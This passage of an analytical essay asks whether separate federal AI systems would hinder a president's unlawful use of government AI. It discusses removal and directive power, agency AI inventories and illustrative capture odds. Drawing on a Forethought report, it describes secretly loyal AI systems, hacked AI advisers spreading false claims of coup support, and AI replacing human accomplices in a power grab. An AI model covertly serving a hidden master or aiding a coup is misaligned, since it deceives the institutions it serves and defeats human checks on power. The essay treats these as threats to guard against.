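# Whether separate government AI systems constrain an executive with unitary legal authority

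## What the dispute is about

United States government agencies largely buy, build and run their own artificial intelligence (AI). The Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Justice, for example, have separate systems, and no central system runs them all. People who worry about the abuse of state power disagree over whether this separation limits what a president could do with the government's AI. Some regard it as a largely accidental safeguard. Others think it would slow down a hacker but do little to constrain a president.

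Suppose a president wants ten agencies to use their AI systems against an opposing party's donors. The tax agency would select the donors for audit, the benefits agencies would reopen their claims, and the law enforcement agencies would search their records for something to charge them with. The dispute is about what would stand in the way of this unlawful plan. One answer is each agency's separate software, data and contracts. The other is the officials who would have to carry out the plan and the courts that could stop them.

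### Many systems, one chain of command

Two kinds of separation are easy to confuse. Technical fragmentation means that government AI is divided among separate models, software, data stores, networks and contracts. Divided authority means that the legal right to give orders is split among people or bodies that cannot command one another. The American states have both, because their fifty motor-vehicle agencies run their own systems under separate state governments, and the president commands none of them. Ten federal departments can run systems that are just as separate, but this is only technical fragmentation, because all ten secretaries answer to the president.

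Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made much the same distinction for computer networks in an essay that FEE republished as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*. He treats the number of computers in a system as largely independent of the number of people or organizations who ultimately control them. A content delivery network, which keeps copies of web pages on servers near their readers, has many machines and one owner. An online community, by contrast, can depend on a single forum whose owners have little power, as long as the members have agreed to move elsewhere if the owners act maliciously.

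Buterin gives several reasons for decentralization, and they do not all require the same kind. Spare machines protect against accidents, and scattered targets cost more to attack, but protection against collusion requires participants who decide independently. He also warns that four jet engines are safer than one unless a rogue factory employee put the same fault into all four. He is writing about blockchains, which have no commander-in-chief, so the analogy with government is loose, but the warning still applies. Duplication gives little protection against a cause that reaches every copy, such as an order from a common superior that all the subordinates obey.

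How much it helps to keep government AI systems separate depends on who is attempting the capture, which means gaining effective control of the systems for purposes the law does not allow. An outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service, has no authority to command anyone, so it must break into each system or deceive the people who run it, though a supplier shared by several agencies may make this easier. A subordinate, such as an agency head or a system administrator, has lawful access to some systems but must still get into the rest. A president can send orders to the staff of every system through ordinary channels, and the staff are used to following such orders and usually have a duty to do so. A president who uses captured systems to extend presidential power illegally is carrying out an executive coup, also called a self-coup. Hardly anyone doubts that separate systems make an outsider's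 work harder, so the dispute is about whether they also constrain the leader.

### What an agency AI system consists of

An AI system in a government office is usually several products combined. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* describes an example at the Veterans Affairs cybersecurity center, where staff review possible security incidents with the help of an application from Andesite AI. The application runs on Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, and uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model. The tool therefore depends on three companies, as well as the department's own data and analysts.

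The following table sets out the layers and the people who can alter each.

| Layer | What it is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained AI that produces the output | The developer can update, restrict or withdraw it. The agency can choose another |
| Hosting | The computers and networks that run the model | The cloud company, or the agency's own technology office, which can also suspend permission to operate |
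| Application | The software that sets the model a task and connects it to other tools | The contractor or the agency's programmers |
| Data | The records that the system reads or learns from | The agency that keeps the records, within the limits of privacy law |
| Contract | The price, the length and the permitted uses | The agency's contracting officers and the supplier, by agreement. The government can usually end it alone |
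| Staff | The people who run the system and act on its output | Agency managers and, above them, the president |

Contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed federal AI uses whose origins agencies disclosed, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). This gives private companies influence over several layers of government AI systems, though how much varies. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), by law professor Rozenshtein, gives the example of Llama, a model that Meta releases for anyone to run. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team the president created in 2025, used Llama to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email, and Meta had no way to refuse. Agencies can also design their systems so that they depend little on any one model. Katie Noyes, chief AI officer of the Federal Bureau of Investigation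 (FBI), said of the bureau's models that "we can plug and play," according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026).

The layers also do not divide along the same lines. Ten applications in ten agencies may rest on one company's model or cloud. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that a Treasury inspector general examined five AI tools that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) choose which tax returns to pursue, and that all five drew on a single data warehouse. A count of applications would treat those tools as five separate systems. Sometimes an agency cannot even count its AI applications. The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) recorded the FBI's complaint that commercial products may contain AI that a buyer has no way to verify.

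### What an order can demand

A president might order an agency to stop using an AI system, replace it, use it for a new purpose, or connect it to other systems. These orders differ a good deal in technical difficulty, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Stopping an AI system is the easiest option. An administrator closes the accounts or cuts the connection, and the agency loses whatever work the system was doing. When President Trump ordered agencies in February 2026 to drop Anthropic's products, the Office of Personnel Management ended its trial of Claude almost at once, FedScoop reported.

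To replace a system, an agency needs a substitute that fits the existing application and passes a security review. Under the same order, some systems were much easier to replace than others. The Treasury told FedScoop that about 100 of its engineers had moved to rival coding tools without trouble, but two NASA chatbots, one in pilot and one still in planning, had no obvious alternative model.

Giving an AI system a new purpose can take almost no work or be impossible, depending on the system. A general-purpose language model takes on a new job when someone writes it new instructions. One part of the Department of Health and Human Services already uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programs, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Screening the same documents for something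 else would be a small technical change. By contrast, software that recognizes items in a storage room cannot be instructed to choose taxpayers for audit. For most systems, the agency would need different data, new testing and perhaps a supplier willing to allow the use.

Joining systems usually takes the most engineering. Someone has to match records about the same person across databases that identify people differently, open one network to another, and decide which record to use when two conflict. These problems arise even within a single agency. ExecutiveGov reported that the IRS warehouse's web page advises staff not to rely on its data in place of the source systems for operational decisions.

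The plan against the donors would require agencies to use their systems for new purposes, but it may not require joining those systems. Campaign finance law already puts the names of larger donors on the public record. The White House could send one list to ten agencies, and each could run it through its own software. Keeping the systems separate would then protect the donors only to the extent that each system was hard to redirect. Separation would be a much greater technical obstacle to a plan that depended on combining tax, health and immigration files into one profile of each person.

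### How much AI the agencies use

The best public count of the federal government's AI comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agency spending and management. OMB published its consolidated 2025 inventory on April 14, 2026, with 3,611 "use cases," according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI for some part of its work, so the inventory does not count individual machines or models. Microsoft's Copilot alone accounts for 102 entries, by Government Executive's count.

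Many of the entries describe AI that is not yet in use or has been retired. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports 1,818 use cases in deployment or pilot. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's data file, lists 1,040 deployed and 440 in pilot, a total of 1,480. It also lists 1,479 in pre-deployment and 314 retired, and subtracting those from all 3,611 entries leaves exactly 1,818. The higher figure therefore seems to include 338 entries that appear under none of the four stages, probably because their stage was left blank, so 1,480 is the safer figure for AI in actual or trial use.

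Other published figures need similar care. According to news reports, 56 agencies made submissions, while Brookings and AI Analytics find 41 with individual use cases. Some accounts put growth since 2024 at 105% and others at about 70%, because they start from different 2024 totals. Part of the growth also reflects changes in what agencies report. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 mainly because it began reporting research projects it had previously left out, its spokeswoman told FedScoop.

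Reported AI use is concentrated in a few agencies. Health and Human Services, NASA, Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice reported 1,893 use cases, a little over half the total, while the 11 small agencies in the Brookings analysis reported 60. Agencies labeled 445 use cases "high-impact," which broadly means that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious consequences for people. Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security account for 384 of these, according to AI Analytics. A president who wanted to use government AI to hurt particular people would find most of the declared high-impact uses in those three departments.

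The inventory also has large gaps. OMB exempts the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and any AI that forms part of a national security system, so the count omits the AI closest to the armed forces and foreign surveillance. OMB also lets agencies report 20 common office uses, such as drafting documents and sorting email, on a collective list instead of individually. Agencies leave out other uses too. According to FedScoop, the FBI disclosed 50 use cases in January 2026 but later said it had approved 139 and would include the newer ones in the next inventory. The IRS counted 225 use cases in December 2025, but AI Analytics shows only 129 for the whole Treasury Department, which includes the IRS. The Small Business Administration omitted a fraud-detection pilot with the data company Palantir, although its inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, according to FedScoop's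 *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*.

### The unitary executive and the two positions

Whether ten agencies amount to ten decision-makers or one depends partly on constitutional law. Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in a single president. Supporters of the unitary executive conclude that the president must be able to control everyone who exercises that power. As Rozenshtein recounts, the argument has mostly been about the removal power, the president's power to dismiss an official. The Supreme Court upheld that power in 1926 but allowed Congress to shield the heads of independent agencies from it in 1935. By 2020 the Court had moved most of the way back toward presidential control, and it continued in that direction in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. A further, less settled claim is that the president also has directive power, the power to tell an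 official how to use authority that a statute gives to that official. Neither power makes an unlawful order lawful, but the difference between them matters when an official receives a bad order. A president with removal power alone can dismiss the official but still has to find a successor who will carry out the order.

Supporters of separate systems argue that anyone who wanted to misuse the government's AI would have to gain control of many systems one by one, each with its own supplier, security approvals, data and staff. Each additional system would take time and increase the risk of being discovered. They conclude that agencies should keep their AI systems separate, because a single shared system would let one order or one intrusion take effect everywhere.

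Those who emphasize the president's power of command reply that separate systems are a weak obstacle to a president who can direct or dismiss the people in charge of all of them, since giving ten orders is little harder than giving one. They think the main constraints are officials who refuse unlawful orders and laws that protect those officials or let a court block the order in time.

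## The case that dispersed systems impede capture

Supporters of separate systems make either a stronger or a weaker claim. The stronger claim is that dispersion prevents capture, because nobody can take over every agency's AI and so turn the government's AI as a whole to unlawful ends. The weaker claim is that dispersion makes capture slower and riskier, because taking over many systems requires more accomplices and leaves more witnesses. A single successful capture would refute the stronger claim, but not the weaker one if the attempt took longer, or was discovered sooner, than it would have with a shared system.

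### What an intruder has to get past

If ten agencies share one AI system, an intruder with no authority over any of them can gain access to all ten by breaking in once. If each agency has its own system, the same break-in yields only one agency's model, data and tools. The intruder then has to start again at the next agency, where the software may have none of the same flaws.

Agencies also keep their records in different forms. In 1965 a committee under the Yale economist Richard Ruggles found more than 600 major data sets in 20 federal agencies, on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, according to Kraus's *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (2013), a history by a Census Bureau researcher. Scholars had trouble learning what data existed. Edgar Dunn, a consultant later hired by the White House budget office, found that the files differed in organization and level of detail, and he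 considered matching records a bigger problem than gathering them in one place. An intruder would face similar mismatches without the official support that Ruggles and Dunn had, and could not ask the agencies' staff for help without risking exposure. But the mismatches would not matter to an intruder who, like the president in the donor example, did not need to combine the records.

Separate passwords and logs also make capture harder. A stolen administrator account normally opens only one agency's systems. Each agency also keeps its own logs of who used a system and when, so an intruder who alters logs to hide a break-in has to do so again at the next agency, where different administrators are watching. Agencies lose some of this protection if they adopt a common login service or send all their logs to one office, though they may have good security reasons to do so.

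Using several suppliers limits the damage from a corrupt one. An employee at one AI company can tamper with that company's models but not with a rival's. Companies also set different conditions of use, so one may refuse a request that another would accept. This helps only if the supplier can refuse, which Meta could not do with Llama because the model's weights were available to download.

Finally, each system has its own administrators, analysts and contractors. A plot that depends on insiders has to recruit some of them at each agency, and anyone it approaches may refuse, talk or make a mistake. If each accomplice independently has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, twenty accomplices carry about a 64% risk of exposure. Unlike passwords, the need for accomplices could hinder a president as much as it hinders a hacker, at least until AI loyal to one leader replaces these workers.

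### How much ten systems help

A simple calculation shows what must be true for the strong version to hold. The probabilities are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic, and are not estimates for any real agency.

Suppose an attacker without authority has a 50% chance of taking over each of ten systems, and success at one does not affect the chance of success at another. The chance of taking all ten is 0.5 to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. If the agencies shared one system with the same defenses, the chance would be 1 in 2, so separation makes complete capture about 500 times less likely.

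However, the attacker may not need all ten systems. The next table gives the chance of taking at least a certain number of them, when it does not matter which ones. Each figure is the number of combinations of successes and failures that would be enough, divided by 1,024.

| Systems the attacker needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| All 10 | 0.001 |
| Any 8 | 0.05 |
| Any 7 | 0.17 |
| Any 5 | 0.62 |
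| Any 3 | 0.95 |
| Any 1 | 0.999 |

Taking three particular systems is harder than taking any three of the ten. The chance of taking all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, which is still more than a hundred times the chance of taking all ten. Needing three particular systems may be the more realistic case for federal AI, since three departments hold most of the declared high-impact uses. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar from the research organization Forethought, points out that, similarly, a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

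The calculation also assumes that the ten systems fail independently. If there is a 10% chance that the attacker finds a flaw common to all ten, perhaps in a shared model or cloud service, the chance of taking all ten rises from about 0.1% to about 10%, and the separate defenses hardly affect it. Forethought expects something like this in a rushed military build-up, where AI that designs many weapons systems may reuse the same software, so a few flaws could open most of them to attack.

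An attacker can also try again after a failure. Suppose the attacker tries every remaining system once a month, with an independent 50% chance of success each time, and keeps each one it captures. Capturing one system would take two months on average, and capturing all ten would take a little under five, so the other nine systems would add less than three months. The attacker's chance of holding all ten would rise from about one in a thousand after the first month to 52% after the fourth.

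The argument from the risk of exposure is stronger. If defenders notice one attempt in ten, the same attacker has an 82% chance of taking a single system before anyone notices, but only a 13% chance of taking all ten. Separation would make it much harder to work unseen, though it would not stop a patient attacker who could still do so. This supports the modest version of the case, provided that whoever notices the attack can do something about it.

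### Several suppliers for military AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar discuss future AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. They want the armed forces to get the systems that design and pilot autonomous weapons from several AI projects.

The main reason given for using several AI suppliers is the danger of secret loyalties. A secretly loyal AI system would appear to serve the institution that uses it while advancing someone else's interests, most likely those of an executive at the company that built it. If one company supplied all of a country's military AI, a secret loyalty or security flaw could affect every unit. Outsiders might lack the expertise to check the systems, and the company's own checks would be unreliable because the AI doing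 the checking might be disloyal too. With several suppliers of similar ability, corrupting one would not be enough for a coup, and the suppliers' systems could monitor one another. This resembles counterbalancing, the practice of keeping several armed forces under separate commands so that each can oppose a coup by another.

Forethought wants variety among AI developers as well as weapons manufacturers, because buying from several manufacturers would not help if they all relied on the same company's AI. Users can also undo this variety by preferring one product. In one of the report's scenarios, several companies supply AI advisers to the military, but most personnel use the best one. A group of officers hacks it and has it tell everyone at once that their coup has broad support.

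The paper pairs this recommendation with a rule that no one person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and suggests two ways to apply it. Different officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could use a large force only by going through human subordinates. Alternatively, a large force could act together only after several people had approved the order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. Either way, compliance depends on how many people must cooperate to use the force, not on how many suppliers built it. Drones from ten suppliers would still break the rule if they all obeyed one person.

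That distinction limits what the multiple-provider recommendation can do against a president. The recommendation is aimed mainly at people outside the chain of command, such as a disloyal executive at a supplier. The authors see a real risk that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose while seizing power.

They still think the safeguards would help, partly because some are hard for a leader to remove alone. For example, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. But it can switch suppliers, and a policy of keeping several makes that easier. If one company refuses to help with surveillance of the opposition, another may already have a contract and looser terms. Having many suppliers therefore makes the government less dependent on any one of them, which also makes each supplier's refusal a weaker safeguard.

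The point about opportunism is more persuasive. Some leaders might never plan a coup but would take power if an easy chance arose. Having to replace suppliers, rewrite rules and overcome objections in public could deter such a leader, even if a determined one could do all of it. This again supports the modest version, because removing the safeguards only has to be difficult and public.

### Dividing information to divide power

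The idea that scattered records limit power is older than the debate about AI. Ruggles's committee counted the agencies' data sets because it wanted the government to create a National Data Center, where researchers could use them together. A White House task force endorsed the plan in October 1966. By then Congress was holding hearings on it, and Flow's *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022) describes the state as the participants' main worry.

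Representative Cornelius Gallagher, who led the House investigation, acknowledged that the planners did not intend to compile dossiers on individuals. But he worried, as Kraus quotes him, about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by." Canon Michael Hamilton said in a sermon at Washington Cathedral that no safeguard was absolute, because evil men might take control of the center and dismantle its protections. He asked what would happen if a tyrant gained power over the files, but still thought the country should continue cautiously with the plan.

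Congress was less willing. *Americans on File*, a May 1968 newspaper article, reported that the plan had stalled despite five favorable government reports in two years. In August, Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the center until the government had fully explored how to protect privacy, and the government never built it.

Unlike the calculation about hackers, this argument concerned a future ruler. Without a data center, a tyrant would have no ready-made file on each citizen and would have to order officials to assemble one, which would take time and involve many people. But Hamilton's warning about safeguards also applies to separation, because a ruler who could dismantle a center's protections could also order agencies to match their separate files. Congress had blocked the center but had not ended such matching. According to Kraus, *Look* magazine noted in 1968 that agencies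 could already match one another's data and called the result a de facto data center.

Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, made some forms of separation a constitutional requirement in a case about a national census. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*, the court warned that computers could combine data from different sources into partial or nearly complete profiles of individuals. People who did not know what the authorities had recorded about them might avoid unconventional behavior or stay away from political meetings. The court therefore held that agencies could use personal data only for purposes set out in a statute, and that the law had to guard against other uses even when one agency asked another for help.

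The court upheld the census questions themselves. It reasoned that officials could not build personality profiles from the answers alone, but said its view would change if officials could link the answers to other agencies' records, for example through a uniform system of personal identifiers. But it struck down provisions that let municipalities use census answers to correct their population registers, and others that let statistical offices pass individual records, without names, to various authorities.

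The full German text, which freiheitsfoo (2013) reposted, contains the phrase *informationelle Gewaltenteilung*, or "informational separation of powers." The court used it in a fairly narrow sense: a municipality that received individual census records for its own statistics had to keep its statistical work separate from its other tasks. The judges observed that many municipalities had no office responsible for statistics, and that officials with local knowledge might identify the person behind a nameless record. The law for the 1987 census followed this reasoning. According to the Federal Statistical Office's *Volkszählung 87 Datenschutz bei der Volkszählung*, municipalities could receive individual records, without names or addresses, only where state law separated their statistics offices from their other offices.

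This is a useful precedent for separation among agencies that share a superior, since the statistics office and the planning office belong to the same municipality. The court required legal limits on each use of the data rather than relying on incompatible computers to keep the offices apart. It also stressed the importance of independent data protection officers and required statistical offices to log transfers of personal data, so that citizens could learn of them and go to court. A mayor who ordered the two offices to pool their records would break the law and could face a lawsuit, however easy the pooling was. The German case therefore supports separation backed by law, but offers little evidence of how well technical fragmentation would work alone.

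### Many systems, many weak points

One objection is that dispersion replaces one system that the government could defend well with many poorly defended ones. Ten agencies with separate systems need ten competent security teams, and some agencies may not be able to afford one. With a shared system, the government could pay for better staff and closer monitoring.

The earlier numbers show how serious this could be. Suppose that pooling resources cuts the attacker's chance of taking a shared system to 0.1, while each of the ten separate systems still falls half the time. Separation remains about a hundred times safer against an attacker who needs all ten. Against an attacker who needs only one, the shared system is far safer, because the attacker is almost certain to get into at least one of the separate systems. Separation is safer only when the attacker needs at least eight of the ten. A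 break-in at the shared system would expose everything at once, so a government might still accept more small losses to avoid a very large one. Forethought accepts that bringing AI development into a single project could make theft by foreign adversaries harder, but it sees the danger of a coup as a reason against doing so.

The 1960s provide some evidence that scattered files can be badly protected. A 1966 Senate survey found more than three billion records on individuals in federal agencies, and concluded that confidentiality rules were in some instances meaningless or unenforced. According to Kraus, Ruggles told Congress the following year that centralizing files could improve privacy where there had been flagrant abuses. He was defending his own proposal, but the survey gives his argument some support.

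Scattered systems can also be hard for overseers to find. When a Senate subcommittee later spent four years studying federal data banks, it identified 858 of them and complained that agencies had answered evasively, late or not at all. This is a problem for the modest version of the case, which depends on having more witnesses. More staff at more agencies may see more of what goes on, but Congress cannot investigate misuse of a system it does not know exists. The same problem remains today because AI inventories are incomplete.

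Much of the objection concerns secrecy and poor security, which agencies can reduce without sharing a system. The government could require each agency to meet common security standards, report its systems and submit to outside inspection while keeping its own models and data. Small agencies would still need money and skilled staff. If they all complied by hiring the same contractor or installing the same security software, they would again share a weakness that could let an attacker into every system.

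## The case that command overrides separate systems

People who doubt that separate systems constrain a president start from the fact that every federal department head answers to the same president, even if the departments use different contractors and security products. The president can dismiss a head who refuses an order and put someone more willing in charge. One order can therefore reach ten systems that share no code, data or supplier, because it goes through the people who run them.

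In the plan against the donors, the White House would not need the tax agency's passwords or knowledge of its audit software, because the agency's employees already have both. Each agency's engineers would still need time to deal with differences among the systems, but the teams could work at the same time, so ten agencies might finish not long after one.

The argument relies on constitutional law for the claim that the president can dismiss the people in charge. It also assumes that dismissal, or the threat of it, produces obedience, which no court ruling can guarantee.

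### The power to dismiss

The Constitution does not mention the removal of officials except by impeachment, so judges have had to work out who can dismiss them. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts traced the modern rule to President Wilson's firing of Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon. Wilson had acted without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court held that law invalid. Chief Justice Taft, a former president, reasoned that presidents cannot execute the laws alone, so they must be able to choose the people who act for them and remove those for whom they can no longer be responsible.

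Nine years later the Court made a large exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. They reasoned that the FTC did not exercise the president's executive power, because it mainly helped Congress fill in the details of laws and courts decide cases. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protections. The Court began to narrow the exception much later, and in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) it refused to extend the exception to an agency with a single director.

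President Trump tested what remained of *Humphrey's Executor* in March 2025, when he fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of misconduct and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Court upheld Slaughter's removal by six votes to three and overruled the rest of the precedent.

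Roberts began with the text of Article II, which gives the executive power to one person. He argued that officers who help the president exercise that power would be rivals rather than assistants if they could use it against the president's wishes. He found support in the First Congress, which debated in 1789 whether the president could remove the secretary of foreign affairs and chose wording that assumed the president already had that power. The FTC today writes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues in federal court, and Roberts considered all of this executive work.

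Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, read the history differently. In her view, the vote of 1789 settled only that the president could dismiss officers without asking the Senate, not whether Congress could limit the reasons for dismissal. Congress had set such limits for multimember commissions since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted them. She also cited Justice Joseph Story's 1833 warning that unchecked removal would turn officials into "mere tools and creatures of the president."

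Whoever is right about 1789, the president can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. But *Slaughter* did not strengthen the argument from command for most of the government's declared AI, because presidents could already dismiss at will the heads of the five agencies that report over half of all federal AI uses.

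The ruling mainly extends the president's control to regulators that can punish people and companies. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, warned in a separate opinion that the president's combined authority may be greater than the sum of its parts. He wrote that a business out of favor with the White House might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, but might not if it then faced an FTC rule against its trade practices, a workplace safety case and a prosecution for an offense newly created by the securities regulator. Individuals with less money would be in a worse position. Gorsuch was not writing about AI, but the donor plan also relies on many agencies acting against the same target.

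The Court said much less in *Slaughter* about the people below the agency heads, including those who operate AI systems. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court did not decide whether the president can directly remove "inferior officers," who work under a department head, or what happens to the job protections of ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that parts of the opinion were so broad that they could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. Presidents can also gain more control over some of these employees without a new ruling, because civil service law exempts certain policy-related jobs from its usual protections against dismissal. Gorsuch cited a 2026 rule that added tens of thousands of positions to the exempt group.

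### Dismissing officials and making their decisions

The removal power does not automatically include directive power. The difference matters because federal statutes usually give authority to a particular official, such as the secretary of a department. On the strongest version of the theory, a president with directive power could instruct the secretary or make the decision personally.

In 1833 Andrew Jackson used the removal power to stop the government from depositing its money in the Second Bank of the United States. The law gave that decision to the Treasury secretary, William Duane, who refused to stop the deposits. Jackson dismissed him and appointed Roger Taney, who stopped them. The Senate later rejected Taney's nomination, but by then he had carried out the policy.

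Thomas Jefferson took a more modest view of his power over the Comptroller, a Treasury official. He wrote in 1808, as Sotomayor recounts, that he had "no right to interfere in the least" with the Comptroller's work, and that the Comptroller would no more take direction from him than a Supreme Court justice would. The Comptroller seems to have had no formal protection against dismissal. At least for this office, then, Jefferson did not think the power to remove an official included the power to direct him.

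Later presidents claimed more authority over agencies. Ahmed, Menand and Rosenblum (2023) argue that for decades before Ronald Reagan, presidents acquired their management powers mostly through statutes they wrote with Congress. In their account, Reagan broke with this practice when he issued Executive Order 12,291, which put agency action under White House control on the basis of the president's own constitutional authority. Kagan's *Presidential Administration* (2001) describes how Bill Clinton built on this, making the agencies' regulatory work an extension of his own agenda by directing them and publicly claiming the results as his.

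Kagan approved of the practice and offered a legal theory to support it. She argued that when Congress gives a power to the head of an executive agency, courts should normally assume that the president may direct its use. She did not extend this assumption to independent agencies. Her theory was about how to read statutes, so Congress could rule out presidential direction by saying so clearly. It did this for tax audits in a 1998 law that forbids the president to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. A stronger theory, in which the Constitution itself grants the power to direct agencies, would put that law in doubt.

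Kovacs (2021), in *From Presidential Administration to Bureaucratic Dictatorship*, objects that Kagan's way of reading statutes let her avoid the constitutional problem of a president taking over power that Congress gave to someone else. The administrative law scholar Peter Strauss gives the fullest answer to Kagan. In *Overseer, or "The Decider"?*, he argues that when Congress assigns a task to a particular official, the assignment is part of the law that the president must see faithfully executed, so the president may supervise how the official does the job but may not take it over. In *Things Left Unsaid, Questions Not Asked*, he adds that the Constitution's text makes the president commander in chief of the armed forces but describes a relationship with civilian officers that looks more like consultation.

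Kevin Stack also finds reason to take a narrow view of the president's power to direct subordinates. In *An Administrative Jurisprudence*, he bases this on five rule-of-law principles for administration, including that officials need legal authorization for what they do and must justify their decisions. The authorization principle seems the most relevant here, because if a statute authorizes the secretary to decide, a president who decides instead needs authorization from somewhere else.

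Courts have done little to settle this disagreement. Mashaw, another scholar of administrative law, observes that judicial decisions on directive power are sparse, so nearly everyone who writes about it argues from what past presidents did. *Slaughter* does not settle it either, because only the removal power was in dispute. Some of its reasoning would help a president who claimed directive power. Roberts wrote that officers "exercise the President's power, not their own." If so, it is hard to see why they could withhold it. But he also said that the Court was only recognizing that officers under the president's general administrative control must be removable at will.

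For government AI, directive power would mostly spare a president delay and publicity. Without it, a president whose tax commissioner refuses to target the donors must dismiss the commissioner, explain the dismissal and find a replacement before the president's instructions can lawfully reach the audit software. With it, the White House could treat the refusal as having no legal effect and instruct the next official down. The donor plan would be unlawful either way, but staff might find that harder to recognize if nobody above them had been dismissed for refusing to carry it out.

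Strauss accepts that the president has a stronger claim to decide personally in foreign relations and military affairs. The public inventory of federal AI leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, so the argument for presidential direction is strongest for the AI that outsiders know least about. That AI would probably also be the most useful in an executive coup.

### Whose reading of the law counts

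An official who refuses to take part in the donor plan would probably argue that it is illegal. Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed in February 2025, makes that argument harder to use. The order makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on all executive branch employees in their official work. No employee may present a contrary reading as the government's position without permission. Agencies had long treated the attorney general's formal opinions as binding, but the order adds the president's own opinions and applies to independent agencies too.

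Suppose lawyers at a benefits agency conclude that the law does not allow it to reopen the donors' claims. If the attorney general disagrees, the order requires staff to follow the attorney general's opinion. That opinion would also apply at the other nine agencies, so the president would need only one favorable legal opinion instead of ten, even if each agency had its own general counsel. Staff who write the rules for an agency's AI system would have to follow the opinion too, so the system might treat the plan as lawful.

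The order binds only people inside the executive branch. A judge can reject the attorney general's reading, and the order cannot repeal a statute that makes an act a crime. Employees can still refuse an instruction they think is illegal, but they would risk their jobs on a legal view their employer has told them is wrong.

### The odds that ten officials obey

The earlier calculation gave a hacker a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking all ten systems. A president's chance depends on how likely the agency heads are to obey. Suppose each has a 90% chance of obeying an unlawful order, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. That is more than 350 times the hacker's chance, but at least one agency head would still refuse about two times in three.

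If the president can replace each refuser once, and the successor also has a 90% chance of obeying, an agency stays out of the plan only if both people refuse. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each agency therefore complies with probability 0.99, and all ten comply with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The next table repeats the calculation for officials who are less willing to obey. These figures, like the earlier ones, are illustrations and not estimates.

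| Chance that each official obeys | No replacements | One replacement per agency | Two replacements per agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 70% | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

Suppose a president can replace the head of each AI system once, and officials obey 90% of the time. The president would succeed 99% of the time with one shared system and 90% of the time if ten agencies had separate systems and all ten heads had to agree, so separation would not be much of an obstacle. If officials obey only half the time, the same change lowers the president's chance from 75% to 6%. These results depend on the officials and not on the software, so separate agencies can constrain a president a good deal, but only if many of the people who run them are willing to refuse.

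The figures also assume that officials decide independently, which is doubtful because they would all receive the same order, read the same legal opinion, and see what happened to the first person who refused. At the extreme, all ten officials might obey the same 90% of orders and refuse the rest. The president would then get full compliance with those 90% without dismissing anyone, and ten agencies would give no more protection than one. But if all ten refused an order because it was plainly criminal, their successors might well refuse too. Replacing officials works better when they refuse because of their own character than when they refuse because of the order itself.

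A president would presumably choose successors who are more willing to obey than the people they replace. If each successor had a 99% chance of obeying, the chance of full compliance with one replacement per agency would be 99% rather than 90%. But a series of dismissals might make good candidates reluctant to take the job, or senators reluctant to confirm them. Presidents can often appoint acting heads in the meantime, so the Senate may slow a replacement without preventing it.

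Finally, the calculation assumes that replacing an agency head has no consequences and that the head's agreement is enough. Dismissing a department head makes national news, and even with officials who obey 90% of the time, the president would have a 65% chance of having to dismiss at least one. This supports the modest version of the case for separation, since each refusal can warn Congress, the courts and the public. The agency head must also get the staff to do the work, and only evidence can show how far staff slow or refuse presidential orders. But a president may not need every agency. If eight of the ten are enough, and each head has a 90% chance of obeying, the plan has a 93% chance of succeeding without any replacements.

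### The defense of presidential control

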